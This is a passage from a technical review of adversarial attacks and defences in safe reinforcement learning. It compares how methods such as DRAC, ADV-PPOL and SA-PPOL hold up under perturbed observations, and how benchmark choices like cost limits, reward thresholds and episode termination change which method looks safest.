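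Removing parts of the defence gives clearer evidence. Without the worst-case cost estimate, the cost under the linked attack rose to between 4.8 and 27.6. Without the two conditions on reward, the cost stayed below 3 on every task, though the reward fell. The cost estimate therefore appears to account for most of the defence's safety benefit.

### Adaptive and transferred attacks

An adaptive attack is trained or computed against the policy under test, while a transferred attack was made against another policy. If either succeeds, some disturbance within the budget harms the policy under test, and no later test can overturn that finding. If a transferred attack succeeds, it also shows that the attacker didn't need access to the policy. A failed attack proves much less, and a failed transferred attack proves the least, because it may exploit a weakness that this policy doesn't share.

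*Adversarial Policies* (2019) gives an example from a game in which one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. A trained adversary won 87 per cent of games against a fixed policy. After further training against that adversary, the policy lost only about 10 per cent of games to it. But new adversaries, trained against the improved policy, won at least as often as the first one had. Testing the improved policy against only the first adversary would have made the problem look nearly solved.

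An adaptive attack can fail because the policy is robust or because the attacker's search was poor. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) tested a defence that detects and repairs false readings. The adaptive attack had access to the detector and the repair network, yet some rewards rose under it. The paper attributes this to the attacker having to fool the detector and the policy at once, which the defence's randomness made harder. This may be real protection, or a better search might get around it.

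Even retraining the attack for each policy may not be enough. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) ran 432 versions of one learned attack, each with different training settings, against six defences. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against others. If a tester tunes the attack on one policy and reuses the settings on the others, those other policies will tend to look safer. The paper recommends averaging the returns under the worst fraction of attackers, which is the conditional value at risk calculated over attacks instead of episodes. The smaller the fraction, the more the average reflects catastrophic attacks rather than ordinary ones.

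### Attacks from recorded behaviour

Fan and colleagues' demonstration-guided attack is a transferred attack that targets cost alone. The 20 recorded episodes don't mark which states are unsafe, so the attacker has to learn an estimate of the constraint. It also learns a model of how the environment responds and a stand-in policy, then chooses false observations using only these models.

With no attack, the five policies had average costs between 0 and 1.1. At the largest budget shown for each task, the attack raised them to 12 on the driving task, 55 on Drone-Circle, 125 on Car-Circle and about 256 on both Run tasks. It raised costs more than random noise did in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, and the three exceptions were all on the Run tasks. On Drone-Run at a budget of 0.10, the cost was 66 under the attack and 129 under random noise, though the noise result came from a separate,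 smaller set of runs.

The attacker can use recordings of a different policy from the one under attack. Across 11 pairs of policies, recordings of one worked about as well against the other as the target's own, with a median cost ratio of 1.03. Sometimes they worked better. On Car-Run, where violations are very rare, the attacker failed to learn a useful constraint from the target's recordings. With another policy's recordings, the cost under attack rose from 4.9 to 102 in one case and from 0 to 130 in the other. Keeping a controller's data secret would therefore give little protection if somebody has released data from a similar controller.

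Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. They altered the encoded version of the camera image inside the software, not the scene itself, so the test represents a hacked perception system. Cost is the share of a run during which the robot broke its speed or turning limits, or which was lost after it left the track.

| Attack at a budget of 0.1 | Access to the policy | Runs that left the track | Mean cost |
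|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8% |
| Demonstration-guided | None | 17 of 19 | 65% |
| Demonstration-guided | Gradients | 5 of 5 | 82% |
| Action difference | None | 4 of 10 | 35% |
| Action difference | Gradients | 5 of 5 | 84% |
| Maximum cost | Value estimate | 3 of 10 | 23% |

The action-difference attack, a variant of MAD, lost more than half its effect when the attacker had to use a stand-in policy. A tester with only this transferred version would have greatly underestimated the danger. The maximum-cost attack did worse than the demonstration-guided one, even though it used the policy's own cost estimate. That estimate was nearly flat within the budget and mostly led the attacker to slow the robot down. More access therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. The samples are small, and the researchers didn't alternate the attacks within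 a session, so the percentages are rough.

Transferred attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. One defended Car-Circle policy, trained to respond similarly to similar observations, had a cost of 0.8 under the transferred attack and 7.5 when the attacker could use the policy's gradients. On Drone-Run, policies trained on maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks had costs of 108 and 210 under the demonstration-guided attack, compared with 66 for the undefended policy.

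### Attacks on a team

Zhu and colleagues' budget also limits the number of agents whose observations the attacker may falsify. The attacker aims to raise the team's total cost while keeping the team's reward at or above its normal level. One version of the attack follows an estimate of cost, and the other follows an estimate of reward. The researchers choose the affected agents at random so that the results don't depend on picking the weakest ones.

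They prove an upper limit on how much the attack can raise the expected discounted cost:

$$\Delta J_c\;\le\;2m^2\epsilon L\,c_{\mathrm{ind}}\Big(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma} .$$

Here $m$ is the number of affected agents, $\epsilon$ is the size budget, and the attack covers the first $K$ steps. $L$ measures how sharply the policies react to their observations, $c_{\mathrm{ind}}$ measures how much one agent's action can affect the cost, and $p$ is the highest probability that the next state is unsafe. Doubling the size budget doubles the limit, while doubling the number of affected agents quadruples it. With $\gamma=0.99$, the last factor is 1 for one step, 9.6 for ten and 63 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 100.

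This is a ceiling, and actual damage may grow more slowly. In one task, six agents control two robot hands that turn objects around, with a cost of 1 whenever a particular finger moves too far. Against a team trained with a Lagrangian version of PPO, the cost version of the attack produced costs of 8.3 with one affected agent, 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three. The measured cost grew 2.6-fold from one agent to three, while the ceiling grows ninefold. In another experiment on this task, raising the size budget beyond about 0.06 often weakened the attack. A larger budget still allows the smaller disturbances, so this looks like another failure of the search.

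With three affected agents and a budget of 0.06, the average costs for four training methods were:

| Training method | No attack | Random noise | Maximum cost | Zhu and colleagues, cost version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 122.6 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lagrangian | 26.9 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 |

The new attack beat the maximum-cost attack in every row, but by only 3 to 7, which is always less than the standard deviation of its costs. Accounting for how the other agents compensate seems to help somewhat on this task.

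### Are worst-case disturbances realistic?

Worst-case testing can favor a policy that gives up much of its normal reward to survive an attack it will never meet. Sensor faults don't depend on the policy's Q-function, and natural errors aren't selected to do the most damage at every step. Liang and colleagues warn that preparing for impossible disturbances can make a policy too cautious. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) therefore measures reward under no attack, random noise, weaker learned attacks and the strongest available attack, and an overly cautious policy does well only under the last of these.

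Random noise, however, can miss serious failures. With a budget of 0.2 and access to the policy's gradients, the attack of Fan and colleagues drove the wheeled robot off the track in all nine runs. Random noise of the same size did so in none of nine, and costs stayed close to normal. In the hand task, noise caused no violations in the MAPPO-Lagrangian team, but it harmed the MACPO and HASAC teams about as much as the designed attack did. It also lowered those two teams' reward, so an operator might have noticed. Noise is easy enough to include in every test, and a policy that fails under it has a problem even if no one ever attacks it.

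A random test is also short compared with a machine's working life. Suppose a dangerous combination of errors occurs once in a million steps. A test of 100 episodes with 300 steps each would miss it about 97 per cent of the time, but a robot that makes 50 decisions per second would encounter it about four times a day.

Independent noise is also a poor model of many natural faults. If errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, ten in a row will have the same sign only once in 512 tries. But a badly calibrated sensor can read the cart's angle 0.05 too low all day, and low sun can blind a camera for minutes.

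## The test with no adversary, a safety adversary and a performance adversary

Li and colleagues trained adversaries to look for the most harmful disturbances, which random noise can miss. They tested six learning methods with no adversary, against a safety adversary and against a performance adversary. Only two methods, both developed by Li and colleagues, stayed safe in all three conditions. The stronger of the two, DRAC (dually robust actor-critic), also supplied the adversaries for the test, so its success is harder to interpret than the other methods' failures.

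### Dual policy iteration

DRAC approximates an exact procedure for small problems, called dual policy iteration, which improves two policies side by side. The safety policy ignores reward and tries to keep the lowest future value of the constraint function $h(x)$ as high as possible. The task policy pursues reward, using only actions that the safety calculation allows. Each round has four steps:

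1. Evaluate the safety policy. For every state $x$, action $u$ and disturbance $a$, compute $Q_h(x,u,a)$. This is the lowest $h$ that will occur if the agent takes $u$ while the adversary applies $a$, and the agent then follows the safety policy against the most dangerous disturbances.
2. Improve the safety policy. In every state, switch to the action with the best worst case, $\arg\max_u\min_a Q_h(x,u,a)$.
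3. Evaluate the task policy. Compute $Q(x,u,a)$, its discounted return against the disturbances that lower reward most.
4. Improve the task policy. Wherever the safety policy can keep the agent safe, look for the highest worst-case return using only the admissible actions,

$$U_s(x)=\{u:\min_{a}Q_h(x,u,a)\ge 0\}.$$

In all other states, the task policy copies the safety policy. Outside the robust invariant set, the worst disturbances make a violation unavoidable. Li and colleagues consider it pointless to pursue reward there, so the agent only tries to minimize the violation.

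On the integer line, the safety policy ends up choosing −1 everywhere, so even the strongest push can only hold the agent in place. The admissible actions are then the same safe actions as before. Reward rises with position, so the task policy takes the highest one, which gives policy B.

The task policy sometimes has to act at random, because step 4 can resemble rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. Li and colleagues solve this step as a linear program over the probabilities of the admissible actions. The safety policy gains nothing from randomness, because its value already assumes the worst random outcome.

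Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to the best ones for problems with finitely many states. The safety values never fall from one round to the next, so the set of states that the safety policy can protect grows until it is the whole robust invariant set. A small problem can also be solved in two stages, by finishing the safety policy before starting the task policy. Li and colleagues advise against this with neural networks, because the safety estimates would come from different experience than the task policy's and might be poor in the states the task policy visits.

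### DRAC

A walking robot has too many states to list, and no program can try every disturbance in each one. DRAC, which builds on SAC, therefore replaces the exact calculations with neural networks and trains them together.

| Network | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Task policy | Earn a high return while keeping the safety value non-negative |
| Safety policy | Raise the safety value |
| Performance adversary | Lower the task policy's estimated return |
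| Safety adversary | Lower the safety policy's estimated safety value |
| Two return estimates | Predict the task policy's return against the performance adversary |
| Safety estimate | Predict the lowest $h$ when the safety policy faces the safety adversary |
| Multiplier | Set the weight on safety in each state |

During training, the task policy acts in the simulator, and the program randomly picks one of the two adversaries to supply the disturbance. It stores every step along with the reward and the constraint value. It then samples stored steps and adjusts all the networks slightly. The task policy's update raises

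$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,Q(x,u,a_1)+\lambda(x)\,Q_h(x,u,a_2)\,\big]$$

plus SAC's usual bonus for randomness. Here $u$ is the task policy's action, $a_1$ the performance adversary's disturbance, $a_2$ the safety adversary's disturbance and $\lambda(x)$ the weight on safety in state $x$.

Having two disturbances in this formula avoids the weakness of combined adversaries, since DRAC's safety adversary has the same objective whatever the weight is.

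The weight also differs from state to state. A companion paper, *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), used a single weight for all states, so only the average safety value had to be non-negative. Suppose nine states have a safety value of 0.1 and a tenth has −0.5. The average is 0.04, so the single weight falls even though the agent is in danger in the tenth state. DRAC's multiplier network can raise the weight in that state alone.

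Inside the current robust invariant set, the weight should rise where the task policy's action has a negative safety value and fall where the value is positive. Outside the set, training pushes the weight towards a fixed maximum. The safety term then dominates, and the task policy behaves much like the safety policy, as in step 4. (The preprint's pseudocode adds the gradient in this update where it should subtract it, which is probably a slip but would matter to anyone rebuilding DRAC from the paper.)

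### The tasks and the other methods

The three simulated tasks have states of 4, 7 and 17 numbers:

| Task | Goal | Constraint | Agent's controls | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Push the cart to a target as fast as possible | Pole angle within 0.2 of upright | Sideways force in [−1, 1] | Sideways force in [−0.5, 0.5] |
| RacingCar | Follow the edge of a marked region quickly and accurately | Stay between two boundaries | Two inputs in [−1, 1] | Two inputs in [−0.25, 0.25] |
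| Walker2D | Walk as far as possible with little effort | Torso angle within 0.25 of upright, height between 1.0 and 1.8 | Torques at six joints | Forces on the torso and both feet |

The adversary has half the agent's range on CartPole and a quarter on RacingCar. The preprint gives no limit for the forces on the walker, so it's unclear how severe that attack is.

Li and colleagues compared DRAC with five other methods, all based on SAC. SAC-Rew is ordinary SAC with a bonus added to the reward when the agent breaks no constraint. RSAC-Rew has the same bonus and also trains against a performance adversary, following the method of Pinto and colleagues. SAC-Lag uses the Lagrangian method. RAC (reachable actor-critic) learns from which states the agent can stay safe and restricts the policy accordingly, but assumes no disturbances. SAC-RIS, named after the robust invariant set, is DRAC without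 the performance adversary.

Li and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and measured the episode return and the episode constraint violation throughout training. They don't specify whether the violation is the number of steps that violate the constraint or the total amount by which $h$ falls below zero. The choice makes no difference for a policy that never violates the constraint, but it could change the ranking of policies that do.

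### Results

The preprint's results by condition are:

| Method | Adversary in training | No adversary | Safety adversary | Performance adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Rew | None | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| RSAC-Rew | Performance | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| SAC-Lag | None | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| RAC | None | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| SAC-RIS | Safety | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| DRAC | Both | Safe | Safe | Safe |

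The preprint shows these results as training curves, without a table of final scores, so the size of the differences is hard to state precisely. Some objections to the preprint's tests may not apply to the journal version, which Li and colleagues published in 2024.

RSAC-Rew trained against an adversary but still violated the constraints heavily when nothing disturbed it. Robustness to attacks on reward evidently didn't make it safe, even with the bonus for satisfying the constraints.

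Someone who ran only the test with no adversary would have put SAC-Lag and RAC in the same class as DRAC. Both satisfied the constraints without disturbances but violated them under attack. RAC's failure is more informative because RAC already uses a safety value and an invariant set, though it computes them without accounting for disturbances.

The performance adversary also made SAC-Lag and RAC unsafe, whereas the reward-lowering attacks in Liu and colleagues' Run tasks caused almost no violations. A likely reason is that the two adversaries' objectives partly overlap on tasks like CartPole. Li and colleagues note in the companion paper that a violation in CartPole can mean that the pole falls, which also ruins the return. An adversary can therefore lower the reward by tipping the pole.

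DRAC's return was considerably higher than SAC-RIS's, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the performance adversary. The companion paper's version of SAC-RIS estimates returns as if every disturbance came from the safety adversary. Training on those estimates doesn't specifically prepare a policy for disturbances that only slow it down.

More surprisingly, DRAC also earned more reward than SAC-Lag and RAC with no adversary. A policy that stays safe under every disturbance is also safe without any, so SAC-Lag and RAC could have found one too. The best policy for undisturbed conditions must therefore earn at least as much as DRAC's, and SAC-Lag and RAC must have fallen short of it, perhaps because of their settings or because disturbances help a program learn. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a later benchmark, reports a similar effect on a Walker2D task, where a safe learning method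 called PCRPO did better when trained with random disturbances than without them. Either way, DRAC's lead here doesn't mean that a policy can be made robust without losing reward.

### What the test adversaries can show

Both test adversaries came from DRAC's training. Against SAC-Rew, RSAC-Rew, SAC-Lag and RAC, they are transferred attacks, so the violations are real but may be far from the worst possible. The curves therefore can't rank these four methods by worst-case safety. If RAC had larger violations than SAC-Lag, for example, the reason might be that RAC behaves more like DRAC and is therefore easier for DRAC's adversaries to attack.

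SAC-RIS passed, but it too faced only transferred attacks. In the companion paper, Li and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing SAC-RIS against its own safety adversary, on CartPole and on a small drone that had to follow a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5. SAC-RIS finished with no violations on either task, while RAC and a Lagrangian version of SAC violated the constraints substantially.

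DRAC's own result has the opposite problem, because the task policy trained alongside its adversaries and had all of training to learn how to resist them. New adversaries might still beat it, as happened to the retrained policy in *Adversarial Policies*. DRAC has some protection because its adversaries keep changing during training, but the test uses only the ones it has just trained against.

The safety adversary also has the wrong target. It learns to lower the safety value of the safety policy, but the test applies it to the task policy, which may take a different action in the same state. Suppose the agent is in a state with these values of $Q_h$:

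| Action | Push to the left | Push to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy's action | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Task policy's action | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The safety adversary learns to push left, since 0.3 is lower than 0.5. Its only input is the state, so it pushes left whichever policy is acting. Training scores the task policy's action at 0.2 and accepts it, although a push to the right could cause a violation. The test has the same flaw because it uses the same adversary. Dual policy iteration would reject the action because step 4 checks every disturbance.

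DRAC's data collection may leave another gap. In the pseudocode, the program chooses between the two adversaries again at each step. If both are equally likely, the safety adversary supplies ten disturbances in a row only once in 1,024 tries, whereas in the test it supplies every disturbance. The safety estimate can still learn about long attacks by linking single steps together, but the stored data will contain few of the states that a long attack reaches. This matters less when the two adversaries push in the same direction.

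The missing check is to freeze DRAC's task policy and train a new safety adversary against it from scratch. Because only the adversary learns, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A fair comparison would train both a new safety adversary and a new performance adversary against each method's frozen policy. With six methods, three tasks, five seeds and two adversaries, that would take 180 training runs, or more if the tester tries several settings for each attack.

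CartPole would allow an even better check. Its state has only four dimensions, so a grid with 50 points per dimension would have 6.25 million cells. A program could calculate the worst disturbance in every cell for the frozen policy, without a learned adversary. This would be impractical for Walker2D, where the same grid would have about $8\times10^{28}$ cells.

Fresh performance adversaries would also clarify the comparison of returns. Any one adversary gives an upper bound on a policy's worst-case return, because a better adversary might lower the return further. DRAC's performance adversary learned from DRAC's weaknesses, so it probably comes closer to the worst case for DRAC than for SAC-Lag. But DRAC has also adapted to that adversary, which could make DRAC's return look too good. These effects work in opposite directions, and the published curves can't show which is larger.

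### The likely reply from the invariance proof

Li and colleagues could answer that a new attacker is unnecessary because their invariance proof already covers every adversary with the same channel and budget.

SAC-RIS also stayed safe against a performance adversary that it had not been trained against, which Li and colleagues take as further justification for the concept of robust invariant sets. I think this is the strongest evidence in the experiment that the learned safety carries over to new opponents. The same adversary made SAC-Lag and RAC unsafe. However, it was trained to lower reward, and an adversary trained to cause violations might have made SAC-RIS unsafe too.

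The companion paper also directly tests a learned set on a problem with a known answer. An object moves along a line and must keep both its position and its velocity between −2 and 2. The agent can accelerate it by up to 1, and the adversary by up to 0.5. At a velocity of 1, the agent needs a distance of 0.5 to stop without the adversary. The adversary can halve the agent's braking, which doubles the distance to 1, so the agent must start braking by position 1 instead of 1.5. Li and colleagues plotted the learned boundaries over the exact ones, and the two matched well both with and without the adversary.

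So the safety value can be learned accurately when the state has two dimensions. The walker's state has 17, and no exact answer is available for it. The proof also requires the exact $Q_h$ to satisfy $Q_h(x,u,a)\ge 0$ for every disturbance $a$, but DRAC has only an estimate of $Q_h$ and checks it against one disturbance per state. DRAC enforces the requirement with a capped weight on the safety term, so a large enough reward could still outweigh that term. The reply is valid for any policy that meets the proof's conditions, but nobody has shown that DRAC's trained policy does, and testing it against a new attacker could show that it doesn't.

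### Later experiments

An independent rerun of DRAC would help, but the closest later experiments don't include it. *Robust Gymnasium* tests two safe learning methods, PCRPO and CRPO, on Walker2D. These tests add random noise to either the agent's actions or the costs it observes, and don't use a trained safety adversary. CRPO's performance dropped quickly under the noise, and PCRPO held up better.

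Rao and colleagues come closer. They tested their own method, JointSAC, and four others on 11 tasks with a disturbance that tries to break the constraints or stop the robot from making progress. Each method had five training seeds and 300 test episodes per seed, or 1,500 episodes per task. On the Walker2D task with no speed limit, the average results were:

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
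| JointSAC | 2,870 | 0.00 |
| Safety filter | 973 | 0.00 |
| PCPO | 850 | 0.01 |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 3,963 | 0.25 |
| SAC-Lag | 701 | 0.27 |

SAC-Lag had an average cost above zero on nine of the 11 tasks, so its weakness under attack is not specific to DRAC's adversaries. One of the two exceptions was an inverted pendulum, which is much like CartPole. SAC-Lag kept the pole up in every test episode and earned the full reward of 1,000. That task rewards the agent only for keeping the pole up, while Li and colleagues' cart has to reach a target quickly, which gives the agent a reason to take risks with the pole.

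JointSAC's results are also relevant to the reply based on the invariance proof. Like dual policy iteration, the method has been proven safe for problems with finitely many states, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the neural-network version loses the strict guarantee. JointSAC's average cost was above zero on four of the 11 tasks, with a maximum of 0.03. If a failed episode on the worst of these tasks costs 1, as seems likely from the results table, an average of 0.03 means about 45 failures in 1,500 episodes.

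## How benchmark design changes which method looks safest

JointSAC's highest average cost, 0.03, would pass under a cost limit of 5 but fail under a rule that allows no violations. Other design choices matter at least as much as the violation threshold, and they can change how methods rank even when the policies stay the same. Liu and colleagues provide the best published numbers for checking this. They trained seven versions of one algorithm and attacked each in five ways, so a reader can rescore the results under different rules.

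### Seven versions of one algorithm

All seven versions use PPO with a Lagrangian weight that a PID controller adjusts, a combination abbreviated as PPOL. PPOL-vanilla, the undefended version, trains only on true readings. PPOL-random trains on readings with random noise.

ADV-PPOL trains under attack. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent gathers experience while an attacker falsifies its readings. It acts on the false readings but receives the reward and cost of what really happens.
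2. PPOL updates the policy from this experience, and the Lagrangian weight responds to the cost under attack.
3. The program updates its estimates of future reward and future cost. The attacker needs these, although PPO doesn't.
4. The attack budget rises slightly until it reaches its full size, because a strong attacker at the start could keep the agent from exploring.

With $\nu$ for the attacker, the policy's problem becomes

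$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi\circ\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi\circ\nu)\le d .$$

ADV-PPOL(MC) trains against the maximum-cost attacker and ADV-PPOL(MR) against the maximum-reward attacker.

SA-PPOL adapts a defence from ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent gathers its experience with true readings. For each state $x$ that it visited, the program then computes a false reading $\tilde x$ and adds a penalty to the training loss:

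$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde x)\big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The agent learns to act alike on similar readings, but it never experiences what an attack does to it. The original version gets its false readings from the MAD attacker. Liu and colleagues also tried the other two attackers, which gives SA-PPOL(MC) and SA-PPOL(MR).

SA-PPOL(MR) often learned to do almost nothing. The maximum-reward attacker picks a false reading that would lead the policy to a more rewarding action, and the penalty then trains the policy to respond to that reading with the less rewarding action it takes at the true one. On the integer line, policy A stands still at 3 and moves up at 2. When A is at 3, the attacker reports 2, so the penalty trains A to stand still at 2 as well. When A is at 2, the attacker reports 1, so A learns to stand still there too. If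 the penalty outweighs the reward, the agent eventually stands still everywhere.

### One drone task, several winners

Drone-Run is the corridor task with a speed limit. Episodes last 100 steps, and the cost limit is 5. The table lists each policy's reward without an attack, its average cost under each of three attacks, and the mean and maximum of those three costs.

| Policy | Reward | Adaptive MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward | Mean | Worst |
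|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOL-vanilla | 346 | 1.76 | 79.00 | 78.82 | 53.19 | 79.00 |
| PPOL-random | 343 | 31.36 | 0.04 | 33.31 | 21.57 | 33.31 |
| SA-PPOL | 339 | 33.27 | 52.44 | 42.80 | 42.84 | 52.44 |
| SA-PPOL(MC) | 223 | 0.82 | 22.98 | 21.48 | 15.09 | 22.98 |
| SA-PPOL(MR) | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 263 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 13.48 | 5.49 | 13.48 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 226 | 0.00 | 3.58 | 6.62 | 3.40 | 6.62 |

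Among the drones that fly, PPOL-random has the lowest cost under the maximum-cost attack. A tester who ran only that attack would call it the safest and would also prefer it on reward. But its cost is above 30 under either of the other attacks. ADV-PPOL(MR) has the lowest mean and worst-case cost.

PPOL-random's cost under the maximum-cost attack was only 0.04, mostly because the attack was poor. An attacker that truly maximized cost would have caused a cost of at least 33, because it could have used the maximum-reward attacker's false readings. The attacker that was tested cut the drone's reward from 343 to 265 but caused almost no violations.

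Liu and colleagues ran their reward-minimising attack on PPOL-vanilla and both ADV-PPOL versions. On Drone-Run, the costs were 0.0 for PPOL-vanilla, 0.4 for ADV-PPOL(MC) and 1.1 for ADV-PPOL(MR), the reverse of their order in the worst-case column. PPOL-vanilla also kept the most reward, 265 compared with 211 and 214 for the ADV-PPOL versions. All three costs are well within the limit, so a tester who used only this attack would reasonably report a tie on safety and recommend PPOL-vanilla, the undefended policy, for its higher reward. Under an attack of the same size with a different aim, however, PPOL-vanilla has a cost of 79.

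A method also tends to look best against the attacker it trained with. ADV-PPOL(MC) had a lower cost than ADV-PPOL(MR) on five of six tasks under the maximum-cost attack, while ADV-PPOL(MR) had the lower cost on five of six under the maximum-reward attack. A benchmark with only one of these attackers would favour whichever method had used it in training. Mixing the two attackers doesn't solve the problem, because a blend can be weaker than either attacker alone. On Car-Circle, ADV-PPOL(MC) had a cost of 8.99 under the maximum-reward attack and 1.44 under the maximum-cost attack, but at most 0.77 under three blends of the two.

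### Average cost, worst cost and the cost limit

On Drone-Run, the same method wins whether we average over attacks or take the worst one, but the choice changes which methods stay within the cost limit. ADV-PPOL(MC) has a mean cost of 5.49 over the three attacks, just above the limit. Liu and colleagues also tested random noise and plain MAD, under which this policy had zero cost, and their published average for it is 2.75, well within the limit. They describe this as an average over five attackers, but it matches the mean of six conditions, including the unattacked test. Adding conditions in which a policy has no cost lowers its average without making it safer.

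The following counts use all six tasks and show how many each policy would pass.

| Rule | PPOL-vanilla | ADV-PPOL(MC) | ADV-PPOL(MR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without an attack at most 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean over six conditions at most 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Worst of five attacks at most 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Worst of five attacks at most 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| No cost under any attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adversarial training looks like a complete success when judged by the mean, and the two ADV-PPOL versions tie. But it fails at least half the time when judged by the worst attack with the same limit, and ADV-PPOL(MR) is then clearly ahead. Training against an attack still greatly reduced the worst cost, which ranged from 42 to 184 across the tasks for PPOL-vanilla and never exceeded 14 for either ADV-PPOL version.

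A test that allows no cost would be a little unfair to the two methods trained with a limit of 5, since a policy with a cost of 3 under its own attacker has met that limit. A strict test favours methods that aim for zero violations from the start, as DRAC does. A very generous limit favours the policy with the highest reward, because every policy passes and only reward is left to compare. The simplest remedy is to train every method with the limit used in the test.

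### How much reward a safe policy must earn

SA-PPOL(MR) has the lowest cost of any method on Drone-Run, but its reward is only 0.3, compared with 346 for PPOL-vanilla, so its drone has learned to stay under the speed limit by hardly moving. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded from their rankings any policy whose reward without an attack was less than 30 per cent of PPOL-vanilla's. This rule removed SA-PPOL(MR) on three tasks and SA-PPOL(MC) on one.

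Some such rule is necessary, but 30 per cent is an arbitrary figure, and on Drone-Run the winner changes with it:

| Minimum share of PPOL-vanilla's reward | Policy with the lowest worst-case cost | Its cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | SA-PPOL(MR) | 0.00 |
| 30% | ADV-PPOL(MR) | 6.62 |
| 70% | ADV-PPOL(MC) | 13.48 |
| 90% | PPOL-random | 33.31 |

ADV-PPOL(MR) earns 65 per cent of PPOL-vanilla's reward and ADV-PPOL(MC) earns 76 per cent, so a minimum-reward threshold set above either share excludes that method. Raising the threshold therefore favours methods with little defence over cautious ones. On the three Circle tasks, both ADV-PPOL versions earn between 44 and 66 per cent. A threshold of 70 per cent would exclude them from all three, and PPOL-vanilla would then have the lowest worst-case cost on Car-Circle, at 89.

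Whether a method meets a reward threshold depends as much on the reference policy as on the percentage. Liu and colleagues also trained FOCOPS against the maximum-reward attacker on Car-Circle. The defended policy earned a reward of 306, compared with 304 for undefended FOCOPS. Under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, its cost rose to no more than 1.7, while the undefended policy's cost rose to 31 and 49. The defended policy gave up no reward relative to undefended FOCOPS, but it earned only 68 per cent of PPOL-vanilla's 447, so it would miss the 70 per cent threshold if PPOL-vanilla were the reference.

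An undefended policy is also a demanding reference, because a policy usually has to keep some distance from the boundary to stay safe under attack. On the integer line, policy B earned one unit less reward per step because it kept this distance, and no policy that stayed safe against the same pushes could earn more than B. A fairer reference would be the highest reward that any policy can earn while staying safe under attack, but nobody knows that number for a drone. Plotting cost against reward for every policy removes the need for a threshold and lets readers decide how much reward they would give up for safety.

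The 30 per cent rule is also based only on reward without an attack. SA-PPOL qualified on Drone-Circle with a reward of 600, but its reward fell to 84 under the maximum-reward attack, which might be too low for the drone to be useful.

### The attack budget in training and in the test

Liu and colleagues used the same attack budget in training and testing, which is ideal for ADV-PPOL. Suppose that no one pushes the agent on the integer line, but its position reading may be wrong by up to the attack budget. Policy A stops at 3, policy B at 2, and a more cautious policy C at 1. With a budget of 0, all three are safe and A earns the most. With a budget of 1, each policy may stop one cell further up, so A breaks the constraint while B and C stay safe, and B earns more than C. With a budget of 2, only C is safe. The budget chosen for testing therefore determines which policy earns the most while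 staying safe.

Liu and colleagues gave the car twice the budget of the other robots because its tasks are simpler and easier to train. They did not base the budgets in the experiments on measurements of real sensors. Setting budgets this way is reasonable for showing that a method can work, but the resulting costs don't show which robot is safest around people.

The "in-training" evaluation in *Robust Gymnasium* applies the disturbance during both training and testing, which favours methods that can adapt to a disturbance seen in training. Its "post-training" evaluation applies the disturbance only during testing, which favours methods that produce generally cautious policies. For ADV-PPOL, an informative test would use budgets above and below the training budget to show how quickly its protection weakens as the budget grows.

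### Ending the episode at the first violation

PPOL-vanilla could reach a cost of 79 on Drone-Run only because the simulator let the drone keep flying after its first violation. If episodes ended at the first violation, the cost could be at most 2 (1 for leaving the corridor and 1 for speeding), and the average cost would roughly measure the share of episodes with a violation.

Ending an episode at its first bad step favours methods whose violations are rare but long. Take the two policies from the earlier example with a limit of 25. One had 24 bad steps in every episode, while the other had 400 bad steps in five episodes out of 100 and none in the rest. With early endings, their mean costs become 1 and 0.05, so the second policy looks 20 times safer even though its worst episodes are far worse. The new score is right if the first bad step is already a crash, but badly misleading if the bad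 steps are brief contacts with a soft obstacle.

Ending the episode when the agent crosses the safety boundary can also make a performance adversary act as a safety adversary. On the integer line, the performance adversary minimises policy A's reward by pushing A down and holding it at 2, for a total reward of 200 over 100 steps. If the episode ends as soon as A reaches 4, a single upward push takes A there and cuts off all its future reward, which lowers the total far more than holding it at 2. The performance adversary will therefore push A over the boundary, just as the safety adversary does.

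Ending an episode when the agent breaks a constraint lowers its return only if it would have earned reward by continuing. If the agent instead loses a point for every second it takes to reach a goal, ending early spares it further losses, so a performance adversary lowers the return more by prolonging the episode. The agent may also learn to break the constraint on purpose, because that is the quickest way to stop losing points.

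### The bonus for comparison methods

When a method has no safety constraint, benchmarks often add an incentive for safe behavior to its reward. Li and colleagues, for example, gave SAC-Rew and RSAC-Rew a bonus for satisfying the constraints. The size of such a bonus can determine whether the baseline looks safe.

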